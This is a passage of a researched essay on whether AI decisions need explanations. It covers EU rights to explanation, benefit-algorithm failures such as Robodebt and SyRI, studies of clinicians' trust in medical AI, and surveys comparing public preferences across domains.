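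The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points out that explaining a decision does not require handing over the algorithm. A page of formulas would not help most people. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which tells people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a data protection authority or court. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure could address much of the Dutch state's worry about fraudsters.

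The word "actually" seems to rule out unfaithful explanations, which nobody can be sure of avoiding with an opaque model. An authority that uses an interpretable model can describe its rule, but one that uses a neural network would have to defend its explanation method, and may find it easier to switch to an interpretable one.

The ruling leaves a gap because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority might avoid it by having an official sign each one. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that narrows this gap, in which the court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If an official approves every score without thinking, the right would probably still apply, but it might not if the official weighs the score against other evidence.

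Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that a person bases on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Anyone who is seriously affected by such a decision and thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

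The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, for these uses until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not move the date of Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the delay covered the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. Under such a delay, a person refused a benefit in December 2026 could invoke Article 86, and the authority could reply that the law does not yet classify its system as high-risk. She could more safely rely on the GDPR and national rules on giving reasons.

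Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision as well as of the AI system. If an authority lists the main elements of a refusal, such as an income of $450 a week and a limit of $400, it comes close to justifying the refusal. But neither law requires the authority to show that the limit is fair.

### Who has to find the mistakes?

A right to an explanation leaves a person who has lost a benefit to challenge the decision herself. She has to know about the right, request the explanation, understand it, find the mistake and appeal. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights. Even if her appeal succeeds, the authority may correct only her case and keep making the same mistake in other cases.

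Robodebt supports the objection. The people it affected were often poor, and the government recovered money from most of them. Some won at the tribunal, but their wins did not stop the system. In the Dutch case, too, a parent could not have discovered from her own file that the model treated foreigners as riskier, because finding that out requires comparing many files.

Individual challenges often reveal that a system is faulty. The former student's case led the government to concede that averaging was unlawful, and a class action then won compensation for hundreds of thousands of people, including many who could never have sued alone. Auditors would also find it hard to know where to look without complaints. And a person who cannot pay her rent needs the decision in her own case corrected now, which an audit next year will not do.

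This is a good reason to keep the right, but it does not address the complaint that authorities can ignore what individual cases reveal. To remedy that, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions. It also wanted agencies to explain their automated decisions in plain language, make clear how people can seek a review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness and bias. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead new federal regulation.

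Outside groups can also do some of this work. The organisations that challenged SyRI did not need to show that it had wronged a particular person, and their victory ended the system for everyone. They could win because the court treated the state's secrecy as a fault in itself. If citizens had first had to prove that SyRI made mistakes, that secrecy would have kept them from getting the evidence.

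## What do clinicians and patients need from medical AI?

A benefits office needs a legal ground for every refusal, but doctors may use a drug whose mechanism nobody understands if good trials show that it works. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from examples like this that doctors should also be free to use an opaque AI system that passes equally good tests.

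### London's argument

London starts with structural engineering, where explanations do justify trust. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to predict how a bridge will behave, so they can explain why it needs thicker steel and other people can judge the explanation. Those who insist on explainable medical AI expect medicine to meet the same standard.

London's next premise is that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, because they know too little about the causes involved. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century without knowing for certain why it works. Researchers usually have a theory of why a new drug should help, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Some treatments based on plausible theories have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much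 of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

London concludes that in medicine, test results are usually better grounds for trust than explanations. Like Peters, he points out that human judgement is often opaque too, for example when a doctor decides whether a treatment suits someone older and sicker than the people in the trial. If an opaque AI system is more accurate than the alternatives, choosing a simpler one means some patients go undiagnosed. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice".

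He also thinks readable models make people more likely to mistake a pattern for a cause. One model linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of returning to hospital, but a doctor who learns this still doesn't know what to do about it.

London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test each system on data from several places and then compare it with standard care in trials that follow new patients, and he wants hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards. Computational reliabilists ask for similar evidence. London's argument does not support systems that have only done well on stored images, such as the COVID-19 detectors.

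### How AI differs from a drug

A drug's effect is more stable than a model's performance. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on the scanner, the mix of patients and the way staff record data. The model's maker can also change it overnight with an update. London can reply that drugs, too, work differently in patients who are older or have other illnesses, and that regular audits would reveal when a model's accuracy had changed. This reply is sound, but hospitals would have to keep paying for the audits, which makes trust in AI more expensive than the comparison with aspirin suggests.

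Another objection is that a trial measures how well a model works for groups, not for an individual patient. A model that is right for 92% of the majority and 82% of a minority who make up a fifth of patients is right 90% of the time overall, and that average doesn't show the difference between the groups. MIT describes an experiment in which models that looked for three conditions in chest X-rays did well overall, but the accuracy of most of them varied with patients' sex and race. Testing each group separately would reveal such gaps, though it cannot cover every combination of traits that makes a patient unusual.

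London answers that drug trials have the same limit, and that doctors already make up for it with their own judgement. But a doctor who prescribes a painkiller can see within hours whether it helps that patient. If a program misses a patient's cancer, the doctor may not find out for years, so she has much less to base her judgement on.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and that a system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. An opaque system is right in 95% of cases, but doctors accept its answers 40% of the time. An interpretable system is right in 90% of cases, and doctors accept its answers 80% of the time. If they accept right and wrong answers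 equally often, they diagnose 86% of cases correctly with the opaque system and 88% with the interpretable one.

This is a good argument if explanations make doctors use a system more. It would fail where doctors are willing to use an opaque system anyway, as the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial were.

### What the Swedish trial measured

The planners of that trial decided in advance that screening with AI would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval is within the limit, so the AI procedure passed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women gave evidence that cancer detection had not declined.

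Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the detection rates of 80.5% and 73.8%, these counts imply that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet the cancers found and missed total 420 with AI and 355 without. Standard screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers in a later round, and others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so the higher detection rate is a less certain benefit than it looks. The interval cancers are more reassuring, since 43 were of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, though Gommers and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. The trial shows that radiologists can do 44% less screen reading without missing appreciably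 more cancers, but it does not show how many lives AI would save, because its main outcome was interval cancers.

The trial's results are also useful to an individual woman. About one in 645 participants in the AI group had an interval cancer, which is a good estimate of her own risk unless she knows of something that sets her apart from the others. Gommers and colleagues also found that the improvement in detection was consistent across ages and breast densities, but detection did not improve for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

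### The model that thought asthma was good for pneumonia patients

Some dangers appear in a model's record only after patients have been harmed. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

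The pattern in the data was real. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous in people with asthma that they treated these patients aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. They died less often because of this earlier and more aggressive care, but the model could not detect that cause.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that asthma halves the risk of death. Researchers test it on other patients from the same records, who received the same care, and 5% of those with asthma died, exactly as the model predicted. If the hospital now sends patients with asthma home because of their low scores, their death rate rises to 20%. More past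 data would not have revealed the problem, because every record dates from before doctors used the model.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network. They could have corrected for asthma, but they did not know what else the network had learned. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a newer kind of interpretable model called a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input, and doctors can look at each contribution as a graph.

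*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that this model had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of low risk, probably for the same reason. Nobody noticed this in the 1990s because the readable rules mentioned neither condition. The newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, which supports Rudin's side of the dispute over accuracy.

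London thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this case. He points out that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, and that hospitals could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed hospital care at all, since nobody had tested it for that.

He is right about the mistake, but someone still has to notice it. Reading the rule exposed the danger without putting anyone at risk. A trial of the kind he recommends would also have exposed it, but possibly only after people with asthma had died in the trial.

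Doctors may still miss a false rule when they can read the model. The asthma rule looked wrong because they already knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, and they might have accepted an equally false rule about a less familiar condition. Repairing the model is also harder than finding the fault. Doctors can remove the points it subtracts for asthma, but they cannot work out from the records how many to add, because so few patients with asthma went without the extra care.

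### A false hope at the bedside

The researchers who found the asthma rule were studying a whole model before any hospital used it, whereas a doctor treating a patient usually gets a post-hoc explanation of one output. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the network may have found the shadow of an infection or just a texture that the scanner produced. The doctor will be inclined to assume that it found whatever she would have looked for herself.

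Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly on data from the hospital that supplied the training data and from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's further worry that people may find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, has issued guidance that calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

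*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can do this. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions the model had used.

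Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The reported changes from that figure give the following accuracy with AI.

| | AI's answer only | AI's answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models, even though some of them highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that bone density reveals age, and that the model must therefore be using age to diagnose pneumonia, which is hard to work out from a heat map.

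If the figures are accurate, AI without heat maps improves accuracy on average as long as its bias affects fewer than about one case in five. With heat maps, the threshold rises to about one in three. The estimates are uncertain, so the true thresholds could be quite different. Patients over 80 would bear most of the harm regardless of average accuracy.

The experiment tested only one style of explanation, and clinicians saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. In a hospital, they might notice after a few weeks that the program found pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient, but they would learn this from the program's record rather than from the heat maps.

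### What explanations do to clinicians' trust

For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, and three found no significant effect. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and complicated or incoherent ones could lower trust. The five positive results are weak evidence, because one of the ten studies had only two physicians and none had a low risk of bias.

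In one study, annotations accompanying an AI's advice helped doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnose X-rays more accurately, but did not help radiologists. This makes sense if the annotations mainly show people where to look, since radiologists already know. In another study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The same team had earlier interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists and found that they often skipped explanations that were long or told them nothing new, and that some read explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

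*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) tested how doctors respond to wrong explanations. In the study, 44 cardiologists and cardiology trainees read 20 electrocardiograms. A simulated AI gave a diagnosis, which was right in 70% of cases, and a written explanation. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. The readers did not rate the wrong explanations significantly lower than the correct ones. Readers who thought better of the explanations also tended to trust AI more, and this correlation was stronger for trust at the end of the study (0.71) than at the start (0.27). Trust rose significantly among trainees but not among specialists.

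Some increase in trust was reasonable, since the AI was right more often than the readers usually were. But the explanations seem to have increased trust whether or not they were correct. With 44 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings, so it does not show that cardiologists cannot recognize bad explanations.

More recent studies have found both small and large benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction. The review rated only 8 of about 51 studies as having a low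 risk of bias. The most rigorous of them found that people trusted counterfactual images more than two other kinds of explanation, but its participants had no medical expertise.

Written explanations from language models may do better than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups. One group worked without the model, and the others saw its diagnosis in its standard form, with a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The physicians who saw the step-by-step reasoning made the most accurate diagnoses. A physician can compare such reasoning with the image and the patient's history, which makes errors easier to detect, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict. Each group had only 23 to 30 members, so the experiment needs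 repeating.

It also matters whether a study includes bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians' decisions more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct, so any feature that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised accuracy.

### How a tool earns trust on the ward

Clinicians also form their opinion of a tool by using it and by listening to colleagues. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a deep-learning program called Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mark Sendak, Madeleine Clare Elish and colleagues described its introduction in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020). They defined the problem with the clinicians, left decisions to the doctors' discretion and kept collecting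 feedback, rather than putting much weight on making the model interpretable. Specialist nurses watched the scores and phoned the treating doctor, so the warnings came from a colleague who could answer questions about the patient.

Sendak and colleagues helped build the system, so they are not neutral observers. Trust that spreads between colleagues can also be unjustified, as with Ferrario and Loi's naive enthusiast, who has only heard others praise the program. Such trust is better justified if the colleagues find out what happened to the patients. A nurse who has followed up 50 warnings knows roughly how many were false alarms on her own ward, which she could not have learned from a trial in another city. She knows less about the patients for whom the program gave no warning, unless the hospital also counts missed cases.

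For an individual decision, a clinician mostly needs to know when to overrule the program. She can judge this better with the program's error rates for similar patients, a list of conditions under which it is known to fail, and any explanation she can check.

### What patients need

Interviews suggest that patients trust medical AI mainly because they trust their doctors. In *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, patients were positive about AI in radiology because they trusted radiologists to use it properly and health organisations to buy it sensibly. One woman in her eighties said of her consultant, "I'm sure he wouldn't suggest it unless he thought it was something helpful". She added that the overstretched National Health Service would not waste money on a useless tool.

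These are reasons to trust the consultant and the health service, but they are good reasons only if someone in the hospital has examined the evidence. *Beyond the algorithm*, a study of radiology and cancer care, argues from sociological work that people's trust in a health system depends on their trust in its doctors, and that doctors in turn get legitimacy from the system. If a hospital bought a bad program, patients could therefore lose trust in doctors who had no part in the purchase.

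Patients must also be able to consent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the AI's. But if neither doctor nor patient can understand how the AI reached its verdict, they can no longer reason about the decision together, as patient-centred medicine requires.

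The comparison with drugs partly addresses this worry. A patient can give informed consent to lithium without learning how it works, as long as she knows its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives. A doctor can give her the same information about an AI-assisted diagnosis if good trials exist.

When a program recommends a treatment, doctors and patients also need to know what goal it was designed to serve. Suppose a program recommends an operation for throat cancer because it gives the best chance of surviving for five years. The patient is a singer, and would accept a somewhat lower chance to keep her voice. Her doctor needs to know that the program ranked the treatments by survival alone, and he needs to tell her. He can do this without following the network's calculations, because the developers chose the goal and can state it in a sentence, however opaque the network is.

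Patients also want someone to answer for the decision. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* reports that patient representatives at a workshop on medical imaging said a human should remain involved. Participants in the study also saw a tension, because AI could improve care most if people trusted it enough to let it work alone. Keeping a human involved seems reasonable even when the human adds little accuracy. A doctor who relies on an opaque program cannot give its reasons, but she can explain why she relied on it, listen to a patient who thinks the result is wrong, and order another test. She can do this only if the hospital gives her the time and authority to disagree with the program.

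### Patients who use AI without a doctor

Someone who checks a mole with a phone app has to interpret the result without a clinician. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied how well laypeople in Britain judge such a program. Their 418 participants each saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a saliency map and two scores. The first score showed how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The second, for reliability, showed how closely the image resembled those the model had learned from. A lesion could score 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability, in which case users should have treated the melanoma score with caution.

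Participants received one of five introductions to the program. Some saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result. Ventura and colleagues then compared participants' ratings with how well the program had performed on the cases they saw.

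Only the warning about altered images reliably changed how closely people's ratings of single predictions matched the program's performance. This effect appeared on only some measures, and mainly in comparison with people who had seen no examples. The ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases. On average, people rated their trust in the predictions at 70 out of 100 and the predictions' accuracy at 72. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so similar that they may not have distinguished between the three.

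Every participant saw saliency maps, so the experiment cannot show whether the maps helped. They never learned which lesions were cancerous, so it is unsurprising that practice did not improve their judgement. Similarly, if a skin-cancer app classifies a mole as harmless, people using it at home often have no quick way to check the result without going to a doctor.

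## Do people value explanations differently across domains?

Drivers, citizens and patients need different things from explanations, but they may not want different things. The 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined cannot show whether they do, because the studies differ in their systems, questions and participants as well as their domains. Asking people the same question about several domains would be a fairer comparison. Only a few researchers have done this, and they mostly measured what people prefer or say they would trust. Such answers do not show whether trust would be justified, because people can want an explanation that misleads them, or be content without one for a system that does not work.

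### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports what 36 members of the public decided when asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. They met in February 2019 in two juries of 18, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose each jury to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on whether someone would reoffend.

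For each use, they voted for one of three imaginary systems:

- System A follows rules that people have written. It is less accurate than a human expert, but people can trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B combines many decision trees. It is as accurate as a human expert, and people know which facts matter to its decisions but not how they matter.
- System C is a deep neural network. It is more accurate than a human expert but gives no explanation.

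| Jurors, out of 36 | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C (no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the two medical cases, 86% and 92% of the jurors chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation. Only 25% chose it for recruitment and 22% chose it for criminal justice. The same people voted on all four cases, so differences between participants cannot explain the gap. At least 23 of the 31 jurors who accepted an unexplained stroke diagnosis must have wanted some explanation in the criminal justice case.

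One juror pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors diagnosed the stroke. Another compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order of the balls. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job, and thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted the authorities to be able to discuss the decision with the offender, though some thought AI might instead correct human prejudice.

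The recruitment result is the least reliable. Both juries heard the same presentations, but the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. The witnesses also differed between the domains. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes.

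The organisers also built the trade-off into the question by setting the accuracy of the three systems to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complicated one, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and explainability. Criminal justice may be such a case, since the short list of rules that Rudin describes predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Some of the eight jurors who chose system C there might have preferred an equally accurate system they could read.

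Jurors had to accept the stated accuracy. A real patient would need evidence that the system does better than a specialist, and 33 votes out of 36 don't provide that evidence. No one tested whether the explanations jurors wanted in criminal justice would have helped people find biased decisions.

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation of every AI decision might go against what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different domains.

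### Eight decisions in Denmark

A larger survey suggests the opposite. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) asked 643 Danish adults to imagine AI helping to make eight kinds of decision about them. For each kind, respondents rated their agreement that each of five protections was important, from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree). Two of the protections were that a human can explain the system's decision and that the system performs at least as well as a human.

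| Average rating (1 = most important) | A human can explain the decision | At least as good as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Early retirement pension | 1.59 | 1.69 |
| Police investigation of a burglary | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Consumer loan | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Nursery place | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Car insurance premium | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Parking ticket | 1.78 | 1.80 |

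Explanations mattered significantly less for the last five decisions than for a diagnosis, but the differences are small. A diagnosis and a parking ticket differ by only 0.29 points on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart. For all eight decisions, at least half of the respondents gave the strongest possible answer. The order is also surprising given the juries' results, because Danes considered explanations most important for a medical diagnosis. Ambulance dispatch, also part of healthcare, came second to last.

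Holm and Ploug suggest that these similar ratings may be an argument against separate rules for each sector. This argument is weak, as they partly recognise, because their respondents never had to give anything up. People also rated the other protections highly in every sector, including having a human responsible for the decision and an assurance that the system does not discriminate. If a lawmaker cannot provide all of these, the ratings don't show which one people would give up.

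### Rating and choosing

People can rate explanations as equally important in two domains and still make opposite choices about them. Suppose a woman values an explanation at 10 points in either domain. She values each extra percentage point of accuracy at 3 points when a system diagnoses strokes, but at only half a point when it shortlists job applicants. If she has to choose between a system that explains its decisions and an unexplained one that is 10 percentage points more accurate, the extra accuracy is worth 30 points to her for strokes and 5 for recruitment. She therefore gives up the explanation for strokes and keeps it for recruitment. If a researcher only asks whether explanations are important to her, she says yes for both.

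Jurors both rated the importance of an explanation and voted for a system. For the kidney transplant, 13 jurors called an explanation very or fairly important, but only three voted for a system that gave one. At least ten jurors therefore considered an explanation important but gave it up for accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but those physicians were not asked to accept lower accuracy in return.

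This doesn't account for the whole disagreement. Jurors also rated explanations as less important in the medical cases than in the other two, whereas the Danes rated them as most important for a diagnosis. This may be partly due to the wording, since jurors considered how important it is for a person to receive an explanation, while the Danes considered whether a human could give one. A patient may not want to hear how a network read her scan but still want someone at the hospital to be able to find out. The jurors had also spent days learning about the subject, while the Danes filled in an online questionnaire, and more than half said they knew little or nothing about AI.

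Which result is more useful to a lawmaker depends on whether requiring explanations makes systems less accurate in the domain. If it does, the lawmaker faces the same choice as the jurors and can learn from their votes. If a simple model works just as well, the Danish ratings suggest that most people would want the explanation, even for a parking ticket. Both results measure what people want, so the lawmaker still has to find out whether the system deserves their trust.

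### Choices in finance, law and healthcare

*Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare* (Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm, 2026, *AI & Society*) covers three decisions: whether to grant a loan for a house, whether someone is guilty of assault, and whether a patient at a local doctor's surgery has skin cancer. About 300 Danes considered each decision. They saw six sets of three AI systems that differed in six ways at once, and picked the system in each set that they would trust the most.

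The most important feature in the loan and assault cases was that a professional takes responsibility for the final decision, while in the skin cancer case it was precision. Explainability did not rank first in any of them. In all three cases, the lack of a desirable feature lowered trust more than its presence raised it.

The result for skin cancer fits the juries' preference for accuracy in medicine. It is also harder to attribute to higher stakes, because the researchers picked three decisions that people in focus groups had considered about equally important. However, different people answered about each domain, so the study can't show that the same person applies different standards to different domains, as the juries did.

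Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm measured what people say they would trust. This is closer to trust than a general preference is, but it doesn't show whether the trust would be well placed. A borrower may trust a lending program more because a bank employee takes responsibility for its decisions. That is a good reason if the employee catches the program's mistakes, but the experiments on loans and hospital diagnosis show that people often accept an AI system's wrong answers. The employee's responsibility might still matter to the borrower because it gives her someone to complain to.

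### Why surveys about healthcare disagree

An earlier Danish survey found almost the opposite for healthcare. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,027 people to choose repeatedly between AI systems for use in hospitals. The physician's responsibility for the final decision carried 46.8% of the total weight in their choices, explainability 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

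These percentages depend on which systems the researchers offered. From people's choices, a program estimates a score for each version of each feature. The weight of a feature is then roughly

(score of its best version − score of its worst version) / (sum of these differences for all features).

A system as explainable as a physician's decision had an average score of 1.106 for explainability, and one with no explanation averaged −0.836, a difference of 1.942. For performance, a system significantly better than a physician averaged 0.267 and an equally good one averaged −0.319, a difference of 0.586. The differences for all six features add up to 7.898. Explainability accounts for about 25% of that total and performance for about 7%, close to the published figures.

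No system in the survey was worse than a physician. If the survey had included one that scored 3 points lower for performance than the equally good system, the difference for performance would have been 3.586 and the total 10.898. Performance would have had 33% of the weight and explainability 18%, although nobody's opinion of explanations had changed. Ploug and colleagues themselves think that performance had a low weight because of the versions they offered. The 6.6% therefore means that once researchers have assured people that an AI system is at least as good as a doctor, further improvement matters less to them than an explanation or a responsible physician. It does not mean that patients are indifferent to accuracy.

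The jurors' options covered a wider range of accuracy, since system A was less accurate than an expert. But this cannot be the only reason for the different results, because hardly any juror chose A in the medical cases. The Danish scores allow a rough prediction of how Danes would have chosen between B and C. System B resembles an AI that is as good as a physician but less explainable, which scores −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. System C resembles one that is significantly better but unexplained, which scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. On these scores, Danes would have split almost evenly, whereas the jurors preferred C by 31 votes to 5 for strokes and by 33 to 2 for kidneys.

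The information people received beforehand may explain some of the remaining difference. The jurors had heard from people who understood the consequences of a missed stroke or a rejected kidney. The Danes read a short introduction that described AI as quite good at diagnosis but warned that it sometimes makes errors or treats patients unfairly, and that its suggestions can be hard to explain. The jurors also judged automated decisions and could not choose to make a physician responsible, which the Danes wanted most.

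Participants in the two Danish studies also answered different questions. In the 2021 study they chose the system they preferred, and in the later study they chose the one they would trust most. A patient could prefer a system that leaves her doctor in charge but still trust the most precise system's diagnosis more.

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the 2021 survey for 596 people in Singapore, suggests that answers depend heavily on the questionnaire. Responsibility again came first, with 31.5%, followed by explainability with 27.7%, testing for discrimination with 15.9% and performance with about 9%. Singaporeans thus answered much as Danes had on the same questionnaire, even though Danes' own answers varied between questionnaires. Figures from surveys about hospitals and banks therefore can't be compared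 unless both surveys offered the same features over a similar range.

Ploug and colleagues argue that governments should take such preferences into account, because people should be able to protect their own interests and because elected governments should represent them. They add that preferences alone cannot decide the matter. For example, their survey assumed that the AI system is as good as a physician, and preferences cannot establish whether that is true.

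### Accepting AI and wanting explanations

How willing people are to accept AI in a domain is a separate question from how much they want explanations there. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) found that 280 Italians trusted imaginary AI systems most in insurance, less in medicine and least in personal relationships. Before rating the systems, participants read about the history of AI, about its technical abilities, or, as a comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. The texts about AI did not significantly increase trust, but they were general introductions rather than explanations of outputs, so this result provides little evidence about explainability.

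A survey of 1,300 Danes by the Digital Democracy Centre also found more hesitation about medicine. A third would let AI decide immediately whether they could have a building permit, but only a fifth would use it for a diagnosis. The British jurors, however, asked for less explanation in medicine than elsewhere. These results are compatible, because someone may be reluctant to let a machine diagnose her but still care more about its accuracy than its reasons if it does.

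Neither the juries nor the Danish comparisons of domains covered driving. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023) asked Americans about five uses of AI, including self-driving cars and surgery. They suggest that people may be more willing to use AI than their trust in it justifies, which is another reason not to treat a choice as a sign of trust.

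### An expert's mistakes in two domains

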